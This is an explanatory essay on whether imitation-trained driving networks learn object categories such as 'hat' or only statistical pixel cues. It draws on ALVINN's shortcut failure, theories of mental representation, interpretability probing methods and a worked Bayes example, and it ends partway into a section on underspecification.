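# Whether driving models learn object categories or statistical associations between pixels and vehicle behaviour

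## The hat in the mirror and how driving models learn

A driving model is a neural network that turns camera images, usually together with the car's speed and route, into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Most driving models learn largely by imitation. Engineers record people driving and adjust the network until its output resembles what those people did. They can measure this resemblance fairly easily, but it is much harder to find out what, if anything, the network has learned about the objects in front of the car.

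In a hypothetical example, a driving model slows down and leaves extra room whenever the door mirror of the car ahead shows the brim of the driver's hat. Nobody instructed it to do this. It was trained on recordings from a town where drivers in brimmed hats happened to brake late and wander in their lanes, and the people whose driving it copied kept their distance from them.

One reading is that the model has learned about hats and the people under them. It picks out a hat as a hat, connects it with a kind of driver, and expects erratic driving. On the other reading it has linked a dark curved patch inside a small bright shape to a later motion of the surrounding pixels, and nothing inside it corresponds to a hat. Both readings predict the same braking in the town. They differ over a pale straw hat, which makes no dark curve, and over a black headrest, which does. And a model that recognises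 hats perfectly well could still be wrong about hat-wearers two hundred miles away, where they drive like everybody else. (What a network would need inside it to count as representing a hat is partly a philosophical question.)

### From recorded video to a trained network

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a network to steer. The team mounted three cameras behind a windshield and recorded about 72 hours of video along with the driver's steering. They kept the stretches where the driver was holding a lane, sampled ten frames a second, and included a larger share of curves so that the network would not simply learn to go straight. Each training example was one image and one number, the steering command, written as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. Driving straight gives zero.

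The network itself is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. This one had about 250,000. It takes in an image and puts out a steering command of its own, and the training program compares that command with the human's. The error measure is the mean squared error over N examples:

E = (1/N) × Σ (network's command − human's command)²

If the person was following a curve with a radius of 50 metres (0.02) and the network outputs one of 100 metres (0.01), the difference is 0.01 and the example adds 0.0001 to the sum. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates whether increasing each weight slightly would raise or lower E, and the program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers E. The program repeats this many times with more examples.

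Recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of a car recovering from a mistake. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added shifted and rotated images, as if the car had strayed, and paired each with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

Newer models output more than a steering angle. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the driver-assistance company comma.ai that outputs both a turning curvature and an acceleration, so it could slow down behind a hat. Newer models still learn by imitation, which the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines as learning to match an expert's actions. Some developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out actions in simulation and receives rewards or penalties.

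This procedure includes no label for hats. Besides the video, people supply only the path they drove or a score for driving well. If braking at a dark curve in a mirror lowers the error, the weights shift towards braking at dark curves in mirrors. They would shift just as readily towards using an internal grouping of hats, if the network had one, and the error measure does not distinguish between the two. Useful structure can certainly appear without labels. Bojarski and colleagues never trained their network to find the edges of roads, yet the activity in its first two layers traced the outline of an unpaved road, while a picture of a forest with no road produced mostly noise. This shows that the network is sensitive to something that matters for steering, but a picture of the activity cannot show whether that something is "road" or "long edge between light and dark".

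### Where a hat could get in

Only some driving systems use human-chosen labels at any stage between the camera and the plan. In the older modular design, one program finds objects, another predicts where they will go, and another plans a path around them. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that such systems commonly reduce each moving object to a three-dimensional box, and that later modules cannot recover what the box leaves out. A planner that receives only "car, 12 metres ahead, 30 km/h" cannot brake because of a hat, whatever the recordings contain.

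Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, still uses labelled objects in its system. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes explicit objects, semantic attributes and road elements, which help the company check the car's plans as it drives. The system also uses learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meanings nobody set in advance. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, programmers of early systems chose what to record about a vehicle, such as its type, speed and turn signal, whereas Waymo's network learns how best to describe each object. Its description could therefore include information about a hat brim even if nobody had created a field for one.

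Developers train an end-to-end model as one system, from sensor input to driving output, with no hand-designed interface between perception and planning. Tampuu and colleagues give a good reason for this approach. At night, the only sign of a hidden car may be its headlights reflecting off other things, and a list of object locations would leave that clue out. The same freedom also lets the model learn from the hat in the mirror.

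*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) describes a research model that takes images from one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction, then proposes a set of paths, scores them and picks the best. It was trained on 250,000 driving samples, in ten passes, and on held-out recordings its chosen path was on average 1.40 metres from the human's. The model has no intermediate step that labels objects, although it also learns to estimate depth. Its image-processing front end was trained beforehand and kept frozen, so anything like a category of hats in the model may come from that earlier training rather than from driving. Among commercial systems, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) dates Tesla's move to end-to-end driving to version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut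 to self-driving* (2026) lists Wayve and Waabi as taking the same approach.

Other developers add a language model. Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in 2026, has a 32-billion-parameter part that interprets video from up to seven cameras and a 2-billion-parameter part that turns the result into a path. It also writes out reasons for the manoeuvre and can answer questions about the scene. A model like this can use the word "hat", but the word may not affect its braking.

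The designs overlap a good deal. Waymo's system includes a language model trained with Google's Gemini, and error signals run back through the whole system during training. Understanding AI cites Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy, not an architecture. But the companies disagree about how much the explicit structure matters. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". Axios notes that Waymo stands to gain if regulators agree with him.

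### Cues, shortcuts and tests

Researchers use "feature" for a direction or unit in a network's internal activity that responds to some pattern. They study directions as well as single units because one unit often responds to several unrelated things, as Gagvani and colleagues explain. The imagined model might contain a feature that becomes active when a dark curve appears in a mirror. Calling it "the hat feature" would assume that the model has learned hats as a category rather than a statistical association between pixels and vehicle behaviour.

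The model has certainly learned an association, which is a statistical link between a pattern in the input and an outcome, whatever the cause of the link. The brim is probably also a proxy, a cue that predicts an outcome only because both depend on some third factor. Hats do not make people brake late, but perhaps older drivers in that town are more likely both to wear hats and to brake late.

A shortcut is a cue that works on the training data and fails when conditions change. Goff and colleagues found one in their own simulator, which made new camera views by shifting recorded frames to a different position. This left visual flaws that grew with the shift. A larger shift also represented a car that had drifted further and needed a larger correction, so the model learned to predict the right action from the flaws, which don't appear on real roads.

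The general term for such a change is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which it is later used. A new city can cause it, and so can the model's own driving. Tampuu and colleagues use the term for the second case, in which a small steering error takes the car somewhere the human driver never went, the next error is larger, and the model ends up in situations for which it has no training examples.

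Ego status, meaning the car's own speed, acceleration and route command, is a less visible source of trouble. Many models receive it as input, and a car that has been slowing for the past second will probably go on slowing. Gagvani and colleagues cite earlier work in which models using only past ego status did well on standard benchmarks, and they warn that a model can learn to rely on it instead of the scene. They feed ego status into their own network at a single point, so the network has to combine it with the image before producing a path.

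Those benchmarks were open-loop tests, which compare a model's plan with a recording. In a closed-loop test, the plan changes what happens next. In NVIDIA's example, a model decides to change lanes, and the car alongside carries on as recorded in an open-loop replay but may react in a closed-loop simulation. On 1,434 difficult recorded scenes, the best of six paths from Alpamayo 2 Super was on average 0.911 metres from the real one. Closed-loop runs then revealed collisions and close encounters that this kind of measure misses.

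An open-loop test in the original town is worse than no test, because it rewards the model for slowing down at the hat, as the human in the recording did. A closed-loop simulator rebuilt from the same recordings might also miss the habit, unless someone added a good driver wearing the hat.

### ALVINN at the bridge

Writers on AI often illustrate shortcuts with the story of an army neural network that was supposed to find tanks in photographs but learned to detect the weather or the time of day instead. This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions going back to 1992 and suggests that the story grew out of a question Edward Fredkin raised at a conference in the 1960s.

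Dean Pomerleau developed a tiny driving network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version that shrank each camera frame to 30 by 32 pixels and passed it through five internal units to 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. It learned a road after about five minutes of training on a person's driving. The internal units became detectors for whatever correlated with correct steering, such as painted lines on a highway or the edges of a single-lane road.

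In his thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) describes training a network on two miles of divided highway and then letting it drive. It drove for about four miles, swerving slightly towards or away from passing cars depending on how bright they were. Then it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge and swerved dramatically, and the safety driver had to intervene. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, which retells the episode with Pomerleau's recollections, places it on city streets in 1991, but the thesis, written soon after the drive, describes a highway.

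The network had been steering by the grass of the median, which made a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the training images. The triangle was bigger the further left the vehicle sat in its lane, so its size was a good guide to how far to turn right. Pomerleau's evidence was that the weights from the upper corners of the image were large, while the centre and bottom had little effect on the network's output. The steering error also more than doubled on 32 test images with a guardrail where the grass should have been.

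ALVINN's behaviour on the bridge is about as close as a real case can come to the second reading of the hat. Different brightness in the same pixels produced different steering, and nothing suggests that ALVINN had a category of grass that it failed to find there. ALVINN shows that imitation can produce a driver of this kind, but its network had only a handful of internal units and so hardly any room for object categories. It is therefore weak evidence about what a network with billions of weights contains.

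To fix the failure, Pomerleau first added random speckle to the training images, but this made the steering worse because it hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible. He then altered whole patches of the image, or added new ones shaped like plausible objects, mostly near the upper corners, three out of every four times an image was presented. The retrained network relied mainly on the line at the left of its lane. It crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles, until a change in the road's width disrupted its steering. Snow remained a problem because it reversed the usual pattern in the processed images, where the road looked brighter than its surroundings. A network trained in one condition could not drive in the other.

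Pomerleau argued that more driving would probably not have helped, even if it had included bridges. Over many miles the grass is a good guide. Suppose that using it reduces error by one unit on each of 990 ordinary frames and adds 50 units on each of ten bridge frames. Total error is still 490 units lower, so training keeps the grass. Pomerleau considered giving extra weight to frames where the network and the driver disagreed. He rejected the idea partly because human drivers make mistakes, which the extra weight would train the network to copy, and partly because the bridge would still have to appear in the recording at least once. Likewise, a few careful drivers in brimmed hats, scattered through the recordings, would do little to break the link between the brim and late braking if the two usually occurred together.

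## What would count as representing a hat

ALVINN steered by a dark triangle of grass, but it would be odd to say that its handful of internal units had an idea of grass. Larger networks are harder to judge, partly because people in machine learning use "representation" loosely. Jacqueline Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that they often apply it to any intermediate activity in a network. *Use and usability* (2026) describes the weakest version of the idea, in which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the information affects behaviour. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents how anxious they are. The early layers of a driving model would represent the hat in the mirror, along with the headrest, the weather and the colour of the car, because their activity varies with all of these.

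Since the 1970s, philosophers of mind have worked on a stricter notion of representation, trying to explain how a state inside a head can be about something outside it, and how it can be wrong about that thing. The possibility of error separates a state that means "hat" from one that means "dark curve", because only the first is mistaken when a headrest sets it off.

### Information and function

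Fred Dretske's theory of representation starts with information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on his account, a state R indicates a condition C when the probability of C given R is one, as long as certain background conditions hold. In one of his examples, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where the bell rings only when somebody is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels begin to ring them, the ringing no longer indicates a visitor. Such information depends on local facts, so a hat brim in a mirror could carry information about late braking in one town but not in the next.

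Few states in a network would meet a standard of certainty. Harding therefore measures information by degree, as the drop in uncertainty about a property Z once the network's activity h is known:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose half the images in a test set contain a hat, so uncertainty about the hat starts at 1 bit. If a guess based on the activity is right nine times in ten, for hats and bare heads alike, at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The activity then carries at least 0.53 bits of information about hats.

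In Dretske's sense, a state can carry the information that there is a hat only if there is a hat. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls this notion of information factive. Information alone therefore can't explain how a state could misrepresent something as a hat. To allow for such mistakes, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, since a thing can fail to perform its function, as a diseased heart does. A state gets this function when selection or learning recruits it for what it indicates.

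### The frog and the fly

Working out a state's function from its history is difficult, and philosophers have debated the problem mostly using the example of frogs. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve while moving objects in front of its eye. One group of fibres responded to small dark objects with curved edges. These fibres did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass seven inches from the eye. They responded strongly when the researchers used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when the researchers fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

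Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers". But they reported that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that isn't moving, and that any small moving object can fool it.

Suppose a frog snaps at a pellet on the end of a wire. The frog has made a mistake if its internal state means "fly" or "food", but not if the state means "small dark moving thing". On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Flies and pellets both cause the frog's state, so it would mean "fly or pellet", and anything else that fooled the frog would also become part of the meaning and no longer count as an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, following Jerry Fodor. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation has to deal with it.

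For Ruth Millikan, what a state represents depends on the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system helped the frog's ancestors survive only when the tongue landed on food, so on her view the state means "frog food". Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. A frog's visual system cannot detect nutrients, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for responding to them, and she takes the content to be roughly "small, dark and moving". A frog can still be wrong on her account, as when one with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

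After decades of work, philosophers still seem some way from agreeing on what a frog represents when it snaps at a fly. Nicholas Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, rejects "little black thing" because catching something small and black did not in itself help frogs survive. He also rejects "something worth eating", since the frog has other mechanisms for other prey. He settles on a content he calls "flyish", which is indeterminate between a fly and a flying nutritious object, and he thinks a system this simple supports no more precise answer. Marc Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that the existing accounts all fail to solve the problem and offers another.

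Paul Pietroski invented a case that is closer to the hat. His kimus are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy it, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers, which keeps them away from the snorfs that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps them avoid snorfs. Millikan accepts that the brain state means "fewer snorfs this way", and Shea reaches a similar conclusion for creatures as simple as the ones he studies. Pietroski thinks it means "red", because the kimus would eagerly approach a red flag planted among a crowd of snorfs. In the driving model, the brim corresponds to red and the erratic driver to the snorf, except that the brim goes with the driver the model avoids, while red goes with the absence of snorfs.

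### Four things the brim could mean

Researchers who study the insides of networks face the frog's problem when they label what they find. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the question of what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or "cat-shaped things". Suppose that engineers find a state in the imagined model that becomes active when the car is behind the hat-wearing driver and leads to braking. The state could represent "dark curve near a mirror", "hat", "elderly driver" or "driver likely to move without warning". These coincide so often in the town's recordings that more of the same recordings would not show which one it represents.

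Test cases can distinguish between these interpretations of the state. A curved black headrest in the car of a young, steady driver should activate the state only if it means "dark curve". A pale straw hat on the same driver should activate it only if it means "hat". A bareheaded eighty-year-old man who drives very well should activate it only if it means "elderly driver".

A good test for "driver likely to move without warning" is footage of a bareheaded young driver looking down at a phone, taken before the car begins to drift. It would also help to follow a hat-wearer who drives steadily for ten minutes. The hat is still there at the end, so a state that means "hat" should still be active, while one that means "likely to move without warning" should have faded, provided the model remembers more than the last few seconds.

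No single image is conclusive. If the headrest activates the state, the model may be detecting dark curves, or it may be mistaking the headrest for a hat, as a person might on a wet evening. Larger, sharper images help distinguish the two. A model that mistakes headrests for hats should do so less often as the image improves, whereas one that detects dark curves should keep responding to the headrest because the curve is still visible.

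Function-based theories add the state's history to this evidence, and for a network the relevant history is training. Older versions of these theories relied on evolutionary history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a person. Swampman has no past, so on the older versions he has no mental content. Trained networks raise a similar problem, which Shea avoids by also counting functions that come from learning with feedback.

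On a view like Millikan's, the state means whatever condition made slowing successful during training. An imitating model's error fell whenever it slowed where the human had slowed, whether or not the other car then did anything dangerous. The condition that explains its success is therefore closer to "a car that people here keep away from" than to "a driver likely to move without warning". The two match only to the extent that the town's drivers judged well. On a view like Neander's, the content depends on what the network can detect, so it would probably be the dark curve if straw hats didn't activate the state.

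Shea suggests comparing candidates by imagining that the state matched one of them more closely and working out how much better the system would do at its task. In his example, a toy device travels to a power source. It would arrive more often if its internal state matched the source's location more closely, and a closer match to light intensity would help less. A driving model whose state matched the presence of hats perfectly would still slow down behind careful drivers in hats, so a closer match to the presence of erratic drivers would help it more. This favours "driver likely to move without warning" over "hat" as what the state represents.

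However, Shea also expects states that affect behaviour differently to have different contents. If the model also has separate states for a car that weaves and a car whose brake lights keep flickering, labelling all three "erratic driver" hides what each contributes, and "hat" or "dark curve" is a better label for this state. Shea allows exceptions to both guidelines.

Harding argues that when two properties are correlated in the training data, and researchers cannot change the information about one without changing the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the network represents. If a driving model were trained in a town where only elderly people wore brimmed hats, there could be no fact about whether it represents the hat or the wearer's age.

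### Four tests

Although philosophers disagree about the frog, similar requirements keep appearing in their theories. Harding takes three of them and adapts them to networks that process language. A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information in its task, and if the state can misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts the same three. Harding regards them as building blocks for a theory and not as strict necessary and sufficient conditions. The dark curve calls for a further requirement, about changes in appearance, and a category in the full sense should also combine with other contents. For the hat this gives four tests:

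1. The model's internal activity carries information about whether a hat is present.
2. The model uses that information when it drives.
3. The information survives changes in the hat's appearance and surroundings.
4. The state can be wrong about hats, and it can combine with other contents.

Researchers usually check whether a network holds information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity. They show the network images with and without hats, train the probe to tell the two apart from the activity alone, and then test it on new images. A powerful probe may succeed by learning the task for itself. One precaution is to shuffle the labels and discard any kind of probe that can still learn them, because it must be memorising. Even a well-chosen probe shows only that the information is available. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that availability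 is different from causal use. A driving model could carry information about hats, clouds and shop signs without any of it affecting when the car brakes.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to alter that information inside the model. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a common way of interpreting a unit or direction, which is to change its activity and see how the output changes. Harding's version removes the information about one property and leaves the rest alone. If the model uses that information, its output should get worse in an expected way.

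Her paper gives an example from language. A model completing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If it uses information about singular and plural, removing that information should bring both closer to 50 per cent. A change to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were" might count as worse performance, but it would not be evidence that the model uses information about number. Similarly, removing hat information should make a driving model brake less behind hats without changing how it brakes at red lights. Worse driving everywhere would only show that the removal had damaged the model.

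Removing one piece of information cleanly is hard because the same network activity carries many others. In one method, researchers train a linear probe, delete whatever it relied on, train another, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that a non-linear probe may still recover the property, and that the deletions can destroy information about other things. Researchers can instead swap in the activity from a second image, identical except for the hat, but this assumes that the network represented the second image correctly, which is part of what they are trying to establish.

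The case for testing changed appearances comes from Dretske, who considered ocean bacteria with tiny internal magnets. The magnets lead them down to oxygen-free sediment, where they thrive, but somebody holding a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. It is unclear whether this is a mistake, because the magnets' function might be to indicate oxygen-free water or only magnetic north. Dretske thought this was unclear because the bacteria have just one way of detecting the sediment, so nothing favours the distant condition (oxygen-free water) over the nearby sign of it (magnetic north).

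If a model can detect hats only through dark curves, its internal state could represent the curves rather than the hats. If felt hats, straw hats, woollen hats and a hat seen through a rear window all lead to the same state, "hat" becomes a more plausible description than any one of the patterns. A sceptic can still say that the state means "felt pattern or straw pattern or woollen pattern". Dretske answered that a creature able to keep learning new ways to detect the same thing has no fixed list of patterns for its state to mean. Barry Loewer replied that the list becomes fixed when the creature dies. For a driving model, it becomes fixed earlier if engineers stop adjusting the weights before the car goes on sale. The most informative test images therefore show hats unlike any in the training data. They should also vary the context, since a hat on a pedestrian or on the rear shelf should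 still activate the state even if there is no reason to brake.

Harding tests whether a model has misrepresented something by correcting the suspected error. In her example, a language model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If so, changing only the internal information from "verb" to "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. In the driving equivalent, a model brakes unnecessarily behind a headrest. Engineers change the internal information from "hat" to "no hat" and leave the information about dark curves in place. If the braking stops, there is a good case that the model had misrepresented the headrest as a hat. If the engineers can change only the information about dark curves, they can't make that case.

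*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves error off the list, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. Chalmers treats the possibility of error more as a check on theories of content than as what fixes a particular state's content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) is more favourable to the test. It describes a network that decides whether two things are the same and occasionally gets a pair wrong, and argues that misrepresenting them as the same may help explain the wrong label. It seems right to keep the test for the hat, because "hat" and "dark curve" differ largely in what counts as an error.

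A higher standard is that the model can combine its representation of hats with representations of other things. A person who can think of a hat on the driver ahead can also think of a hat on the back seat, or a hat on the driver in the next lane. A model could keep these situations apart if it had one state for hats and others for who is wearing them and where, but not if it had only a single state for "hat-in-mirror-of-car-ahead". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* reports Chalmers's point that loose talk of "features" obscures the differences between representing objects, properties and relations. Shea credits the simple systems in his book with representations, though they mostly lack the kind of combination found in sentences. A model that met every standard except this one would therefore represent something about hats, but its category would be more limited than a person's.

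### "It only learned statistics"

Some people would say this testing is unnecessary because a driving model learns only from statistical regularities. They argue that such a system can acquire only associations, which are not object categories, so the model has no category of hats, regardless of probe results.

The claim about training is nearly true for pure imitation but less accurate for a model that also learns by reinforcement, because that model's own actions change what happens next. A pretrained front end may also have learned from a different task. Harding notes that when training has several stages with different aims, it is harder to say which task gave a state its function.

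It does not follow that the model learns only associations. The argument depends on the assumption that what a system learns from limits what it can learn. If hats come in many shapes and matter in several ways, one internal grouping might lower the error more efficiently than a separate rule for each shape. Shea discusses ALCOVE, a small network that sorts objects into categories. On his account, its input units represent perceptual features, its middle units particular examples, and its output units categories. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) compared trained networks with criteria drawn from Fodor, a critic of neural networks as models of thought. The networks met several of the criteria but failed those related to causality. These results are old by the standards of the field, but they count against the idea that statistical training can never produce anything like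 a concept. Experiments are needed to find out whether it has produced one for hats in a particular driving model.

The contrast between associations and categories is also less sharp than it sounds, because an association can link vehicle behaviour either to a dark curve in the image or to anything that counts as a hat. For example, nobody can believe the association "people in hats brake late" without having a category of hats.

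People seem to learn many categories from repeated exposure. Shea gives the example of faces. After seeing somebody for a short time, a person can recognise them again, probably using a new representation in a face-processing part of the brain, and that representation refers to the individual whose face produced it. An argument that learning from examples rules out representation would rule it out here too, so it proves too much. But the comparison with people gives no reason to think that a driving network learns the way they do.

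A better objection is that people also have causal knowledge. They know that somebody put the hat on, perhaps to keep off the sun, and that taking it off would not improve the driving. They would stop worrying about the car ahead if they learned that its driver was a careful friend who had borrowed the hat. A model trained on recordings in which nobody swapped hats has had little chance to learn any of this.

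The difference is real, but it mostly concerns what a system expects of people in hats, and someone can know what a hat is while having foolish beliefs about the people who wear them. On some theories, though, causal knowledge is part of the concept itself. Shea says that many theorists think a concept's content depends partly on its relations to other concepts, and that his framework does not cover this. If having the concept requires understanding what hats are for, it is hard to credit a driving model with it, because almost nothing in the model's training score depends on that understanding.

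### Tracking hats and predicting drivers

Whether the model tracks hats is a fact about the network, and whether hats go with erratic driving is a fact about the places where it drives. The two can combine in four ways:

| | Elsewhere, people in hats also drive erratically | Elsewhere, people in hats drive like everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| **The model tracks hats** | It slows behind felt, straw and woollen hats in the next town, where the wearers also brake late. | Two hundred miles away it recognises every hat and slows needlessly behind careful drivers. |
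| **The model tracks only dark curves** | In the next town it slows behind dark brims, usually with good reason, but it misses straw hats and slows behind headrests. | It slows behind headrests and behind careful drivers in dark hats, needlessly in both cases. |

Theories of content differ over what the model's state represents after the car moves to a new city. Chalmers explains that function-based theories rely on correlations in the environment where a system evolved, or possibly where it learned, while informational theories rely more on its current environment. Suppose the state came to mean "driver likely to move without warning" because it correlated with such drivers in the first town. If training fixed this content, the model misrepresents careful hat-wearers in the new city. If current correlations fix it, the state no longer represents erratic drivers, so it doesn't misrepresent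 the careful ones, even though the car brakes just as before. Content fixed by training is more useful for judging a driving model because it lets an engineer describe the needless braking as a mistake.

An engineer could not tell which kind of model is in the car by counting needless stops in the new city. Some of the stops might come from mistaking headrests for hats, and others from predicting that drivers in hats will brake late. More varied pictures of hats and headrests could correct the first error. A model that already recognises hats but wrongly predicts how their wearers drive would instead need recordings of careful drivers in hats, with people driving normally behind them.

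## What learning theory predicts

A simple calculation shows how training can lead a model to associate hats with erratic driving, and why that association can fail in another city. Suppose the model only predicts whether the driver ahead will drive erratically in the next few minutes. A model that imitates recorded drivers learns something similar less directly, from how much room those drivers left.

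### Any cue that predicts

Count an erratic driver as 1 and a steady driver as 0, and let the model output a probability. Without any cue, the output with the lowest mean squared error is the overall rate of erratic driving. If a cue divides drivers into two groups with different rates, the model does better by giving each group its own rate. The error then falls by

gain = p × (1 − p) × d²

where p is the share of drivers who show the cue and d is the difference between the two rates. The gain is above zero whenever the rates differ at all. It does not depend on why they differ, or on whether a person would have a name for the cue.

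In the invented case of the hat, one driver in ten is old. Old drivers are erratic 8% of the time and others 2%, and hats have no effect on anybody's driving. In the first city 60% of old drivers wear brimmed hats, and so do 5% of the others. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a driver in a hat is old:

P(old | hat) = P(hat | old) × P(old) / P(hat)

- P(hat) = 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.105
- P(old | hat) = 0.06 / 0.105 = 0.571
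- Risk with a hat = 0.571 × 8% + 0.429 × 2% = 5.4%
- P(old | no hat) = 0.40 × 0.10 / 0.895 = 0.045
- Risk without a hat = 0.045 × 8% + 0.955 × 2% = 2.3%

Drivers in hats are therefore 2.4 times as likely to be erratic. The second city differs only in that it is sunny and 50% of the younger drivers wear hats too.

- P(hat) = 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.51
- P(old | hat) = 0.06 / 0.51 = 0.118
- Risk with a hat = 0.118 × 8% + 0.882 × 2% = 2.7%
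- P(old | no hat) = 0.04 / 0.49 = 0.082
- Risk without a hat = 0.082 × 8% + 0.918 × 2% = 2.5%

The ratio is now 1.09. The same figures are easier to follow as counts of people:

| Out of 10,000 drivers | First city | Sunny city |
|---|---|---|
| In hats | 1,050, of whom 600 are old | 5,100, of whom 600 are old |
| In hats and erratic | 57 | 138 |
| Bareheaded | 8,950, of whom 400 are old | 4,900, of whom 400 are old |
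| Bareheaded and erratic | 203 | 122 |

The association between hats and erratic driving fails in the sunny city even if the model detects every hat. Using its first-city estimates, the model would predict that 277 of the 5,100 hat wearers there are erratic, about twice the true number. No driver there is any worse than before, but the younger ones now wear hats.

In the first city, using the cue lowers the squared error by only about 0.00009, less than half a percent of the total, but training will reinforce even a small reduction if the network can find it. In the sunny city, using the cue raises the error by about four times as much as it lowered it in the first.

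### If the model can estimate age

A model given every driver's age would predict 8% for old drivers and 2% for the rest, and these predictions would be right in both cities. By the formula above, age is about three and a half times as useful as the hat in the first city. The hat doesn't improve predictions that already use age.

A realistic model would detect age less reliably, since it would see drivers through a rear window or in a mirror. Suppose it judges age correctly nine times in ten, for old and young alike, whether or not they wear hats. In the first city, only half of the drivers it judges to be old are old, because young drivers far outnumber old ones. Among drivers judged old there, the risk is 7.5% with a hat and 3.8% without, so the hat still helps predict risk and training would teach the model to use both cues. In the sunny city, the true risks for drivers judged old are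 5.3% with a hat and 4.7% without, so the model would again overestimate the risk for drivers with hats and underestimate it for those without.

Better eyesight therefore reduces the reliance on hats but may not end it. Age is also partly a proxy, perhaps for slower reactions or poorer vision, so the 8% might not hold in a city that retests its older drivers every year.

### Patterns that people cannot see

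*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that image classifiers use predictive patterns that people cannot see, as well as visible ones. The researchers were trying to explain adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image. Standard training considers only usefulness, so it does not favour robust features over equally useful ones that are not robust.

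To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs from ten classes and picked a new class for each photograph. They changed the pixels slightly until a trained network put the photograph in its new class, then changed the label to match. To a person, the photographs looked mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new network only on these photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right when the new classes had been picked at random, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing. In a second version, every class had a fixed replacement, so the visible content of the pictures pointed to a wrong answer, but the network still got 43.7% right.

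Some of the 63.3% may arise because the adjustments can leak a little visible information about the new class. Leakage is less able to explain the result of the second version. Other adversarial examples carry no useful pattern, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes these as blind spots of a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the fragile features are entangled with patterns that are meaningful to people, while others are artefacts of the data set.

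These experiments used photographs of single objects, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for driving models. They do confirm the arithmetic on real images, because the networks learned predictive patterns that no person could have pointed out. It is less clear whether this is bad. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use such patterns themselves if they could recognise them. A sign of erratic driving that people can't see but that holds in every city would be more useful than a visible one, like the hat, that holds in only one.

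### Same score, different model

Unlike in the cases so far, the recordings often don't determine what the model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

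The simplest case is an epidemic. In its early stages, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so a fast-spreading disease with short infections can fit them as well as a slower one with long infections. The peaks predicted from these two fits can differ by orders of magnitude.

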